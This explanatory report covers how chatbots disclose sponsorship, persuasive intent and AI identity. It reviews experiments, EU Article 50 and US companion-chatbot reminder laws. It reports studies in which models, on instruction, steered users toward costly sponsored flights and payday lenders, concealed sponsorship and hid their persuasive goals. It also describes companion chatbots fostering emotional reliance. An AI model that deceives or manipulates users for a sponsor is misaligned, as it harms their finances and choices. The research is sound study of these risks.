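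Ten publicly downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time. A customer who followed this advice would lose at least $500. The strongest assistants of late 2026 might behave differently.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. The ten models' replies mentioned the sponsored alternative 42% of the time, and 72% of those replies did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. A company that wants customers to know about a sponsor therefore can't rely on the model to disclose it. Software outside the model can add a label every time, as it did in the book experiment.

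Maier and colleagues also had the models act as general assistants with instructions to promote certain payday lenders, whose short-term, high-interest loans could do a customer lasting harm. The customer said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan or lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions by keyword, so the totals could include a few warnings against the lenders, but they found few when they checked a sample by hand.

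When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the ten models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table shows a $600 fare next to a $1,300 one. Earlier research on conflicts of interest similarly found that seeing unbiased advice next to biased advice helped people. A table would probably help less with novels, since a chatbot could include its slanted descriptions in it.

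Customers would have to know to ask for a table. A "Sponsored" label could include a prompt such as "Ask to compare prices", which would give them a way to act on their doubts. But a company could presumably instruct its assistant to keep steering customers toward sponsored products even when they ask.

### Where people would rather see an ad

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a label changes where people want an ad to appear. They took 258 conversations and placed a short ad before, early in, late in or after each answer, leaving the answer itself unchanged. People compared two positions at a time, once with the ads labelled as sponsored and once without labels, and gave more than 18,000 judgments in all.

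The researchers used these to calculate a preference score for each position. The four scores add up to one, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. Without labels, people liked the ad best late in the answer (0.352) and less well after it (0.281). With labels, they preferred it after the answer (0.364) to late in the answer (0.252). An ad before the answer was unpopular with or without labels.

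Labels may therefore influence where companies put ads. People said they would be most likely to click an ad after the answer, whether or not it had a label. They also liked that position best when ads were labeled, but preferred a different one when they weren't, so a company with unlabeled ads would have to choose between the position people liked best and the one where they were most likely to click. ChatGPT generally puts ads after the answer.

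These are stated preferences from people who had to imagine clicking an ad and who knew that each answer contained one. An ordinary user might not notice an unlabelled ad. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zelch and colleagues which found that people can struggle to recognise ads that a language model has blended subtly into its answer. The fact that users find an unlabelled ad smoother to read is therefore a poor reason to leave out the label.

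Under a 2015 policy of the US Federal Trade Commission, an ad that consumers can't identify as one is deceptive if it misleads them into thinking the message is independent or impartial. Many users would object even to open advertising. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues in April 2025, 64.6% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. Several worried that they wouldn't notice a hidden ad because they trusted the AI.

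### Keeping ads out of the model's text

Xu and colleagues propose a design in which the model writes the whole answer before any ads are added. Advertisers submit finished ads in advance, and the company screens them for false claims. Software then inserts the winning ads, labelled as ads, between passages of the answer without changing either. The model therefore cannot invent claims about a product or criticise its rivals on the sponsor's behalf.

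Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they don't need to see anyone's conversation. For each possible ad place in the answer, the company estimates how likely each category is to suit it, multiplies the advertiser's bid for each category by that probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a hotel chain values a place next to text about hotels at $2.00 and one next to text about airlines at $0.50. If a place after a paragraph on accommodation has an 80% chance of suiting hotels and a 10% chance of suiting airlines, the chain's estimated value for it is 0.8 × $2.00 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $1.65. An auction then compares advertisers by these estimated values. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible places, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

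OpenAI describes a similar separation in ChatGPT, except that its ads generally go below the answer. If the model isn't told who the advertisers are, it can't steer users towards them as the chatbots in the book experiment did. A label on the ad is then much closer to a complete disclosure, because the paid influence is confined to the ad. When the model itself promotes products, a label on a product can't show how far the influence extends.

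Keeping ads separate from answers limits how an ad can affect an answer, but the company can still influence answers in other ways. It could instruct the model to favour a business partner. It could also train the model on which answers lead to more ad revenue, and the model might then learn to steer conversations towards shopping without being given any ads. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for the time users spend chatting and puts their trust ahead of revenue, but users can't check this from inside a chat.

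Outsiders could partly check whether ads influence a chatbot's answers. They could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers favour current advertisers, although differences between the plans' models would complicate the comparison. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour, as well as limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. A company can also avoid the problem by not selling ads. The Next Web (2026) describes Super Bowl commercials in which Anthropic contrasted its ad-free chatbot with OpenAI's plans. A company without advertisers has no sponsor's products to promote, though it still wants people to keep subscribing.

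Newer kinds of ad could make separation less useful. The Next Web reported in April that the advertising company Smartly was helping to build ChatGPT ads that converse with the user. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people. Users can already message some advertisers through an ad. If a seller's chatbot answers, the user is in much the same position as the readers in the persuasion condition, and the label at the top won't show which of the chatbot's remarks about rival products to doubt.

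## Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to persuade people of

A chatbot that argues for a political cause raises the same problem as one that sells books, because its purpose can affect every sentence it writes. Since August 2026, European law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. In an experiment that summer, an AI label had no measurable effect on how far a chatbot shifted people's opinions, but showing people what the chatbot was instructed to argue cut the shift roughly in half.

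### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires companies that offer chatbots in the EU to design them so that people learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems used in criminal investigations are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

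The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. One prominent notice that the chatbot is an AI, shown before the first exchange, is usually enough, with repeated reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". The chatbot must also say it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

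The guidelines' exception for "obvious" cases covers only those that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. It is this narrow because people may know that chatbots exist without recognising one.

According to the European Commission, telling people that they are talking to an AI should help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. But Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a chatbot to disclose what it is trying to achieve. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts should also disclose whom they are acting for. A customer who learns that an agent is negotiating for the seller has a clearer reason to be careful than one who learns only that it is an AI, since an AI could be working for either side.

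### One chatbot and three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in the week before Article 50 took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for a particular position with facts and evidence, without revealing that this was its goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages.

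One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Their card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The survey software displayed the cards, and the chatbot wasn't told which card a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the disclosure.

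| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Disagreed explicitly during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

An experiment can be too small to detect a label's effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the label has no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. Before the experiment, they set that size at 3.7 points. Separate tests then ruled out that the label lowered or raised persuasion by that much.

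Adjusted for people's starting attitudes and the policy issue, the label increased persuasion by an estimated 0.06 points. The 90% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 1.97 points to an increase of 2.08, well inside the limits. The label may have changed persuasion by a point or two, but it is very unlikely to have changed it by four points.

### Why an AI label changes so little

The simplest explanation is that the label told people something they already knew. Of those who saw no label, 98% still recognised the chatbot as an AI, and nearly 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed when people were unsure who had written a message.

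In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labeled the argument as written by an expert AI model, labeled it as written by a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and almost 95% of those who saw that label believed it.

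The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Readers who saw the AI label were persuaded about one point less than those who saw the human label, but the difference was not significant. Older readers, however, responded significantly less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

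The same seems to hold in conversation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. These drops did not differ significantly between the two groups.

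Not every study agrees. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. However, a person can rate an argument as weak and still change their mind after reading it. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people perceive them as AI, so an AI label may make a chatbot less persuasive on some subjects.

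Labeling a well-evidenced argument "AI" probably makes it only slightly less persuasive, if at all, because readers can't tell from the label whether the evidence is sound or which facts are missing. A disclosure such as "This chatbot is instructed to make you support the policy" is more useful because it gives readers a reason to look for the missing facts.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

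Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with persuasion-knowledge theory, which the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright set out in 1994. According to the theory, people have ideas about how others try to influence them, and they use those ideas to resist when they recognise an attempt. Someone who knows a caller is selling insurance listens differently from someone who thinks the caller is doing a survey. A disclosure should therefore work best when it reveals an intention people hadn't noticed, and add little when the intention is already plain.

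The results fit this account. People who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher than the label group on a seven-point scale of awareness that the chatbot had been trying to influence them. They reported arguing against it more in their heads, and about twice as many openly disagreed with it. They weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, which gave them a little more opportunity to disagree.

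Even without a disclosure, people's awareness of the persuasion attempt averaged about 4.6 out of 7, so the chatbot's purpose wasn't completely hidden. The card may have helped partly by revealing this purpose before the first argument, so people could read everything with it in mind.

The experiment doesn't prove that recognising persuasion caused the resistance. The researchers asked about awareness and counterarguing after people had given their final opinions, and someone who hadn't changed their mind might be more likely to remember arguing back. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may also understate how much it changed, to avoid seeming gullible. The open disagreement in the transcripts suggests that at least some of the resistance was real.

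### Less persuasion from mostly accurate arguments

Halving a chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily make people's trust better calibrated. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and check them against web sources, and 95.7% counted as accurate. The disclosure therefore mostly protected people from facts that were true but selected to favour one side. People have reason for some caution here, since an advocate leaves out the other side's evidence. But the experiment didn't measure whether they became better at rejecting false claims or recognising omissions, so it can't show that a 6-point shift was more justified than a 13-point one.

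A warning can also weaken a correction that people would benefit from. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the chat, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

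The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 22% abandoned it completely after seeing this warning, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. Democrats and Republicans read opposite accounts of the same chatbot's bias, and the warnings weakened the correction in both groups. People evidently discount advice when told that the adviser is against them, whether or not the particular argument is biased. A rival could exploit this by issuing a misleading warning about an honest chatbot.

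One advantage of disclosing intent is that the disclosure can be true of the specific conversation. If a company discloses that a chatbot aims to correct a common mistake about vaccines, some people will still resist the correction, which is a real drawback. But they also learn something they would probably want to know.

### Limits of the experiment

The intent card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People may have reacted to the chatbot's goal, its methods or the instruction to conceal them. That instruction would make almost anyone suspicious. An honest campaign could leave it out, so its disclosure might have a weaker effect. The experiment also didn't test the effect of naming the campaign, because the researchers presented the chatbot to all three groups as part of a campaign for the policy.

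Participants also saw the card only once, in a paid study that kept them on the page and required at least two rounds of messages. Someone who saw a similar card before every commercial or political chat might soon ignore it, as people do with security warnings. But a real user who disliked the card could leave at once, and the experiment couldn't measure that form of protection.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been unusually persuasive in an earlier study, with effects of about 10 to 21 points. On issues where people hardly change their minds, a disclosure has less persuasion to prevent. Still, the disclosure they tested reduced the opinion shift by about 6 points in the less persuadable half of their issues and about 8 in the other half. The experiment used only one model and one style of argument, and people might react differently to a chatbot that relied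 on emotional stories.

A disclosure also depends on the honesty of the organisation running the chatbot, which has an incentive not to be honest. People who saw the intent card considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The AI label had no such effect. A campaign that can choose between the two will probably prefer the label, which also satisfies Article 50. If the law required both, some campaigns might rewrite instructions they would be embarrassed to publish.

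### Why a warning did less in the shopping experiment

In the experiment on sponsored books, people also learned that the chatbot had a purpose, but the warning and labels did not significantly reduce its influence. The table gives each result as a share of the persuasion without the disclosure. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, and those for the first two rows do not include uncertainty in the amount of persuasion without the disclosure.

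| Experiment | What people learned | Reduction in persuasion | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, policy opinions | The chatbot's goal, position and instructions | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| Salvi and colleagues, choice of book | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which were sponsored | 17% | −3% to 37% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economic beliefs | That the chatbot was biased against their party | 28% | 16% to 40% |

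The ranges for the first two experiments barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But chance could account for some of it, because the book experiment was too imprecise to pass an equivalence test like the one for the AI label.

Differences in what the disclosures told people plausibly explain the rest. The policy card described the position the chatbot would defend and how it would argue. The shopping warning disclosed that the chatbot would promote some books, but not that it had been instructed to make them "significantly more attractive" than the others. The labels also didn't cover what the chatbot wrote about unsponsored books. In the policy chats, everything the chatbot wrote supported the position on the card, so people didn't have to work out which remarks to doubt.

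Specific wording probably matters too. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave one group a general message that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to correct. The warnings of bias against a person's own party reduced persuasion significantly more. But those warnings also appealed to party loyalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being specific.

Changing an opinion also differs from making a choice. People who distrusted the policy chatbot could keep the opinion they already had, but the book buyers had to choose something, often from titles they didn't know, with little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions. A choice can also hide an effect that an opinion scale would show. If a sales pitch makes one book seem 10 points better than its nearest rival and a warning halves that lead, the buyer would still choose the same book.

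Higher stakes are a less convincing explanation. Most of the book buyers would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose, but participants rated the importance of the policy issues at only about 43 out of 100, and changing their minds had no consequences for them. Neither experiment tested whether a disclosure helps more when a decision has serious consequences.

Researchers have not yet separated these explanations. They could show book buyers the chatbot's full instructions, or tell people in a policy chat only that the chatbot "promotes some policies". If the full instructions helped book buyers much more than the original warning did, the content of the disclosure would most likely explain the difference. If they didn't, having to choose between unfamiliar products would be a better explanation. Researchers could also vary the price of the product to test the effect of stakes.

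### Asking the assistant about its instructions

A user could ask a chatbot, "Who is paying you, and what have they told you to do?" It can often answer, because its operator's instructions usually reach the model as text at the start of the conversation, which it can repeat or summarise. It has much less information about how training has shaped its behaviour, or what other software does before information reaches it. In the book experiment, the search results marked which book had a sponsor. If the software had ranked the results by payment without marking them, even an honest chatbot would have had no information about sponsorship to disclose.

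The operator can also instruct the chatbot not to answer. Salvi and colleagues told all their chatbots to refuse to recite or summarise their instructions, including the one whose sponsored books carried labels. In two conditions, they also told the chatbot never to disclose the sponsorship. The policy chatbot had similar instructions, but it revealed its assigned strategy in one of the 1,500 conversations. If honest and dishonest companies' chatbots would both reply that nobody is paying them, the reply doesn't help the user tell which companies are honest.

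Article 50 only partly covers disclosure of what a chatbot is trying to persuade people of. The European Commission expects a truthful answer to "Are you an AI?" and expects agents to disclose whom they represent, but it doesn't ask a chatbot to reveal its goal or a sponsor's payment. Existing EU consumer law might cover a shop's chatbot that falsely denied having a sponsor, because it prohibits misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service.

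Companies could make such answers easier to check by taking them out of the model's control. In the policy experiment, the survey software displayed the instructions, so the chatbot could not soften or deny them. A company's app could include a button that shows the instructions the model received. Some companies will want to keep the full text secret, for instance because it contains security measures. They could publish a short statement of the goal and who is paying, and let an independent auditor compare it with the full instructions and a sample of conversations.

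The guidelines also suggest digital credentials, which could confirm an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. A credential could show that a booking agent represents a particular airline, but not whether the agent has been told to criticise other airlines. Finding that out would take repeated tests of its answers.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Their model is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires political ads to name their sponsors but doesn't cover AI chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would have to require disclosure at the start of the conversation, because people who suspect nothing, like most of the book buyers who saw no labels, have no reason to ask.

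## Required reminders that a companion chatbot is not human

Companies design companion chatbots to sustain a friendship or romance with the user. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, one notice that a chatbot is an AI is usually enough, but several US states require companies to repeat the notice during long conversations. Lawmakers hope these reminders will keep users, especially minors, from becoming too dependent. Two researchers argue that the reminders could make lonely people feel worse. Neither side has much direct evidence, but the case for telling people once, when they might be mistaken, is much stronger than the case for reminding people who already know.

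### Who must get a reminder, and how often

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI, but only some require repeated notices. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Other states may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 125 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

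New York's rule, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers users of every age. A company must give notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not give this opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The notice can be spoken or written, and need only state that the user is not communicating with a human.

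The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours.

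The table also includes Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and Oregon's law. Gluck (2026) compares Oregon's law with those of California and Washington in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| State | In force from | Notice to adults | Notice to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Same as adults |
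| California | January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | AI disclosure, plus a break and "not human" reminder every three hours |
| Hawaii | July 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Either a permanent on-screen disclaimer, or a notice at the start and an hourly break and "not human" reminder |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human | AI disclosure, plus a break and AI reminder every three hours |
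| Washington | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour |

Suppose a company knows that a user is 15, and the user talks to its companion chatbot for three and a half hours without stopping. California requires the company to send at least one break reminder. From January, Washington will require a notice at the start and three more during the conversation. But if the same teenager talks for fifty minutes every night, no conversation will last long enough to trigger even an hourly reminder, however attached the teenager becomes to the chatbot.

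Companies also have to decide when a conversation has ended. Gluck points out that California's law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it isn't clear how long a user must pause before the time to the next reminder starts over. A teenager who stops for dinner after two hours might start again from zero. California's duty to minors applies only when the company knows the user's age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get no reminders. Oregon's law also covers users whom the company has reason to believe are minors, and Colorado's will require companies to estimate users' ages.

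Some of these laws may apply to more than companion apps. According to Tobey and colleagues, those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Gluck thinks the definitions in California and Washington could cover tutors and general assistants. Lawmakers wrote the reminders with lonely teenagers in mind, but under this reading someone who spends an afternoon getting help with a tax return could also receive one.

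### The lawmakers' reasons

Washington's legislature gave its reasons in the law. It found that companion chatbots may offer accessible emotional support, but can also hold long, personalised conversations that influence what people believe, feel and do. It saw a greater risk with minors that chatbots would "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction", which could lead to emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material or the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's legislature was concerned that minors might think they were talking to "a human being or a sentient entity".

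Lawmakers were alarmed by lawsuits and news stories that linked young people's suicides to extended interactions with chatbots, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026). In New York, Governor Hochul's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting republished, presents the reminders as a way to "interrupt extended use". An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include them.

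A reminder might correct a child who thinks the chatbot is a person, weaken the attachment of someone who knows it isn't, or interrupt a session that has gone on too long. It could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A teenager can know that a character is software and still talk to it until three in the morning. A prompt to take a break would probably help that teenager more than a statement about what the chatbot is, but neither New York's law nor Washington's requires break prompts.

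The findings in the Washington and Hawaii laws don't explain the choice of interval either. Hawaii's bill required reminders every three hours until a committee of both chambers replaced that interval at a late stage, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026). The final law requires hourly reminders for known minors.

### The case that reminders could do harm

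Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, objected to these laws in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that people who feel attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human, that this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment, and that a reminder may deepen distress. UW-Milwaukee's release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, summarises the article.

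The claims about knowledge and attachment rest largely on what users report about themselves. In an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius describes a study the two researchers did of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot openly advertised as an AI. These users formed lasting friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI. The policy experiment in which almost everyone recognised the chatbot without a label also supports the claim about knowledge, though those people were discussing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot.

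Users' accounts are good evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is not human, but weaker evidence that reminders don't work. A study of attached users leaves out anyone who tried a companion, remembered that it was software and lost interest. A reminder might also affect users by bringing to mind something they already know. The accounts are also limited evidence about children, because Replika's users had chosen a product sold as an AI. Laestadius accordingly limits the claim to "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

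Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in chatbots because they don't expect software to judge them, tease them or spread what they say. Decades of research on relationships have found that confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder that the listener isn't human might therefore encourage a user to reveal more and grow more attached. There is evidence for each step, but the researchers infer the overall effect.

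This argument is hard to combine with the claim that reminders are useless because users already know the chatbot is not human. If they know, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. A reminder could still have an effect by bringing the chatbot's nature to mind, but then it could also bring to mind reasons to keep some distance. An experiment could test which effect is larger.

The claim about distress draws on research into a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relationships with AI companions, one participant wrote while confiding in a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that there seemed to be no one else. This person was already thinking about the chatbot's nature, so the example can't show how much distress a notice would add,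 although it is easy to imagine a badly timed one hurting.

Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. Some described feeling suicidal afterwards. But a scheduled notice differs from an unexplained change in a companion's personality because it leaves the companion as it was. A user might take the change as a rejection, which seems less likely with a notice that everyone gets.

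The most serious claim is that a reminder could encourage a vulnerable person to end their life in order to join the chatbot. The evidence for this is individual cases. Campos-Castillo refers to one young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to do this. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly using chatbots and had both written about "shifting" to another reality, an idea from an online community. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that stress and poor mental health could have caused both this interest and the risky chatbot use, so one may not have led to the other.

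These cases show that such a wish can arise, but not that a reminder would make it stronger. They still justify some caution, because even a very rare harm this severe could outweigh a small benefit to many people. Companies should at least avoid describing a companion as "not real" or as belonging to another reality when they could call it a computer program.

Some of the criticism is about wording that New York's law doesn't contain. Higley's article describes the law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the section in force requires only a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. A company can therefore comply without telling users that the companion has no feelings for them.

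### A chatbot introduced as "Sam"

Identity may matter more when people have some reason to think they are talking to a person. Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross tested this in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. They had 22 adults each talk to two chatbots in random order. Both chatbots followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals, but the researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam".

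People wrote longer answers to Sam than to Chatbot D12, felt that they had revealed more, and found the conversation more comforting. They also rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. Most of them suspected that both were chatbots, so the introduction seems to have affected even people who didn't fully believe it. But the researchers changed the name along with the claimed identity, and "Sam" sounds friendlier than "Chatbot D12", so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from believing, or half believing, that Sam was a person.

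However, people rated D12 as slightly friendlier than Sam and expressed stronger emotions to it, both positive and negative. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two. The study had only 22 people and short conversations, so the size of any of these differences is uncertain.

The result is still a reason to forbid false claims of humanity and to correct mistaken impressions early, before people have said things they would only tell a person. It gives less support to a reminder in the third hour, because the experiment compared ways of introducing the chatbot and did not test reminders that interrupt a conversation. Laestadius agrees about false claims, and told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about whether it is human and that companies should not market one ambiguously.

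People in the experiment also wrote less to a chatbot labelled as one, which complicates the prediction that reminders lead people to confide more. But in at least one other experiment, people told a chatbot more than they told a human. The topic may explain the difference. People have little reason to fear judgement when they describe their fitness goals, and may enjoy talking to a person about them, but they may prefer to tell software a humiliating secret.

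### Not human, but perhaps a little sentient

Laestadius suggests that people may know that a chatbot isn't human yet feel that it is "still a bit sentient", a possibility that the statutory wording mostly doesn't address. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but attribute intentions to it. A notice that the user isn't communicating with a human doesn't contradict a belief in sentience, since a user could accept the notice and still think that the companion suffers when they log off.

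Companions often encourage such beliefs. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that expressed their own needs, including one that constantly asked a user to reassure him that she loved him. Another participant said her companion had changed "from being more like a tool to being more like a person". *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a chatbot whose expressions of care may have reinforced a participant's reliance on their romantic relationship. A user might read dozens of messages like these in the three hours between notices.

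Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. But "I missed you" doesn't clearly contradict "I'm not human", so a companion chatbot could keep expressing hurt and longing to an adult while the company sent every notice on time.

More informative wording might help. In the experiment on political persuasion, disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a far larger effect than an AI label. A companion app could tell users that the company designed the character to express affection and earns money when people keep subscribing. Users who feel guilty about leaving would then have a reason to question that guilt. This wording could also hurt more than "not human" does, so companies would need to test it before showing it to people in distress.

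### What companies could find out

Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Laestadius told Kokal that the reminders' effect on people in crisis is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval to try. The major chatbot companies hold the relevant data. Laestadius would like them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are.

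The new laws won't by themselves produce evidence on whether reminders help users. From July 2027, California will require companies to report annually how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. Hawaii will require similar reports from 2028. Neither state requires companies to report what users did after a reminder, and both restrict the official report to the listed items. Companies will therefore record whether they sent reminders, in case someone sues them, but they have no duty to find out whether the reminders helped.

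A company could test these notices by randomly varying them within the law. It could send some adults in New York the plain statutory sentence and others a gentler version that suggests telling a friend about the problem. In states that require no periodic reminder, it could compare users who get reminders with users who don't. It could also test the break prompt separately from the statement that the chatbot is not human. California's law puts both in one message, so if teenagers logged off sooner after seeing it, nobody could tell which part was responsible.

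Shorter sessions alone wouldn't prove that a reminder was good for people. Someone may log off to go to bed, or because they feel ashamed of having nobody else to talk to. In a useful trial, researchers would follow users for weeks and ask about loneliness, sleep, contact with other people and what they think the chatbot is.

Detecting rare harms requires very large trials. If 3,000 people received a reminder and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a thousand people in a million would be seriously harmed. Only a large company or a group of companies could run a trial big enough to rule out much smaller risks, and the trial would need clinicians monitoring the results and a way to stop it early.

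### A fixed clock or a response to the user

A rule requiring reminders at fixed intervals is easy to enforce. A regulator can check a company's records to see whether it sent a notice every three hours, and in California an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But fixed timing ignores the content of the conversation, so the same notice might appear while a user is getting a recipe or seconds after they describe being abandoned by a partner. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and want research on when to send them and when to pause them.

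The laws in New York, California and Washington require reminders "at least every three hours", which sets a maximum gap but lets a company send one sooner, such as after two and a half hours if the conversation is calm. The company can't delay a reminder until a crisis has passed, because the laws make no exception for one. To avoid interrupting a crisis, it would have to send reminders early routinely.

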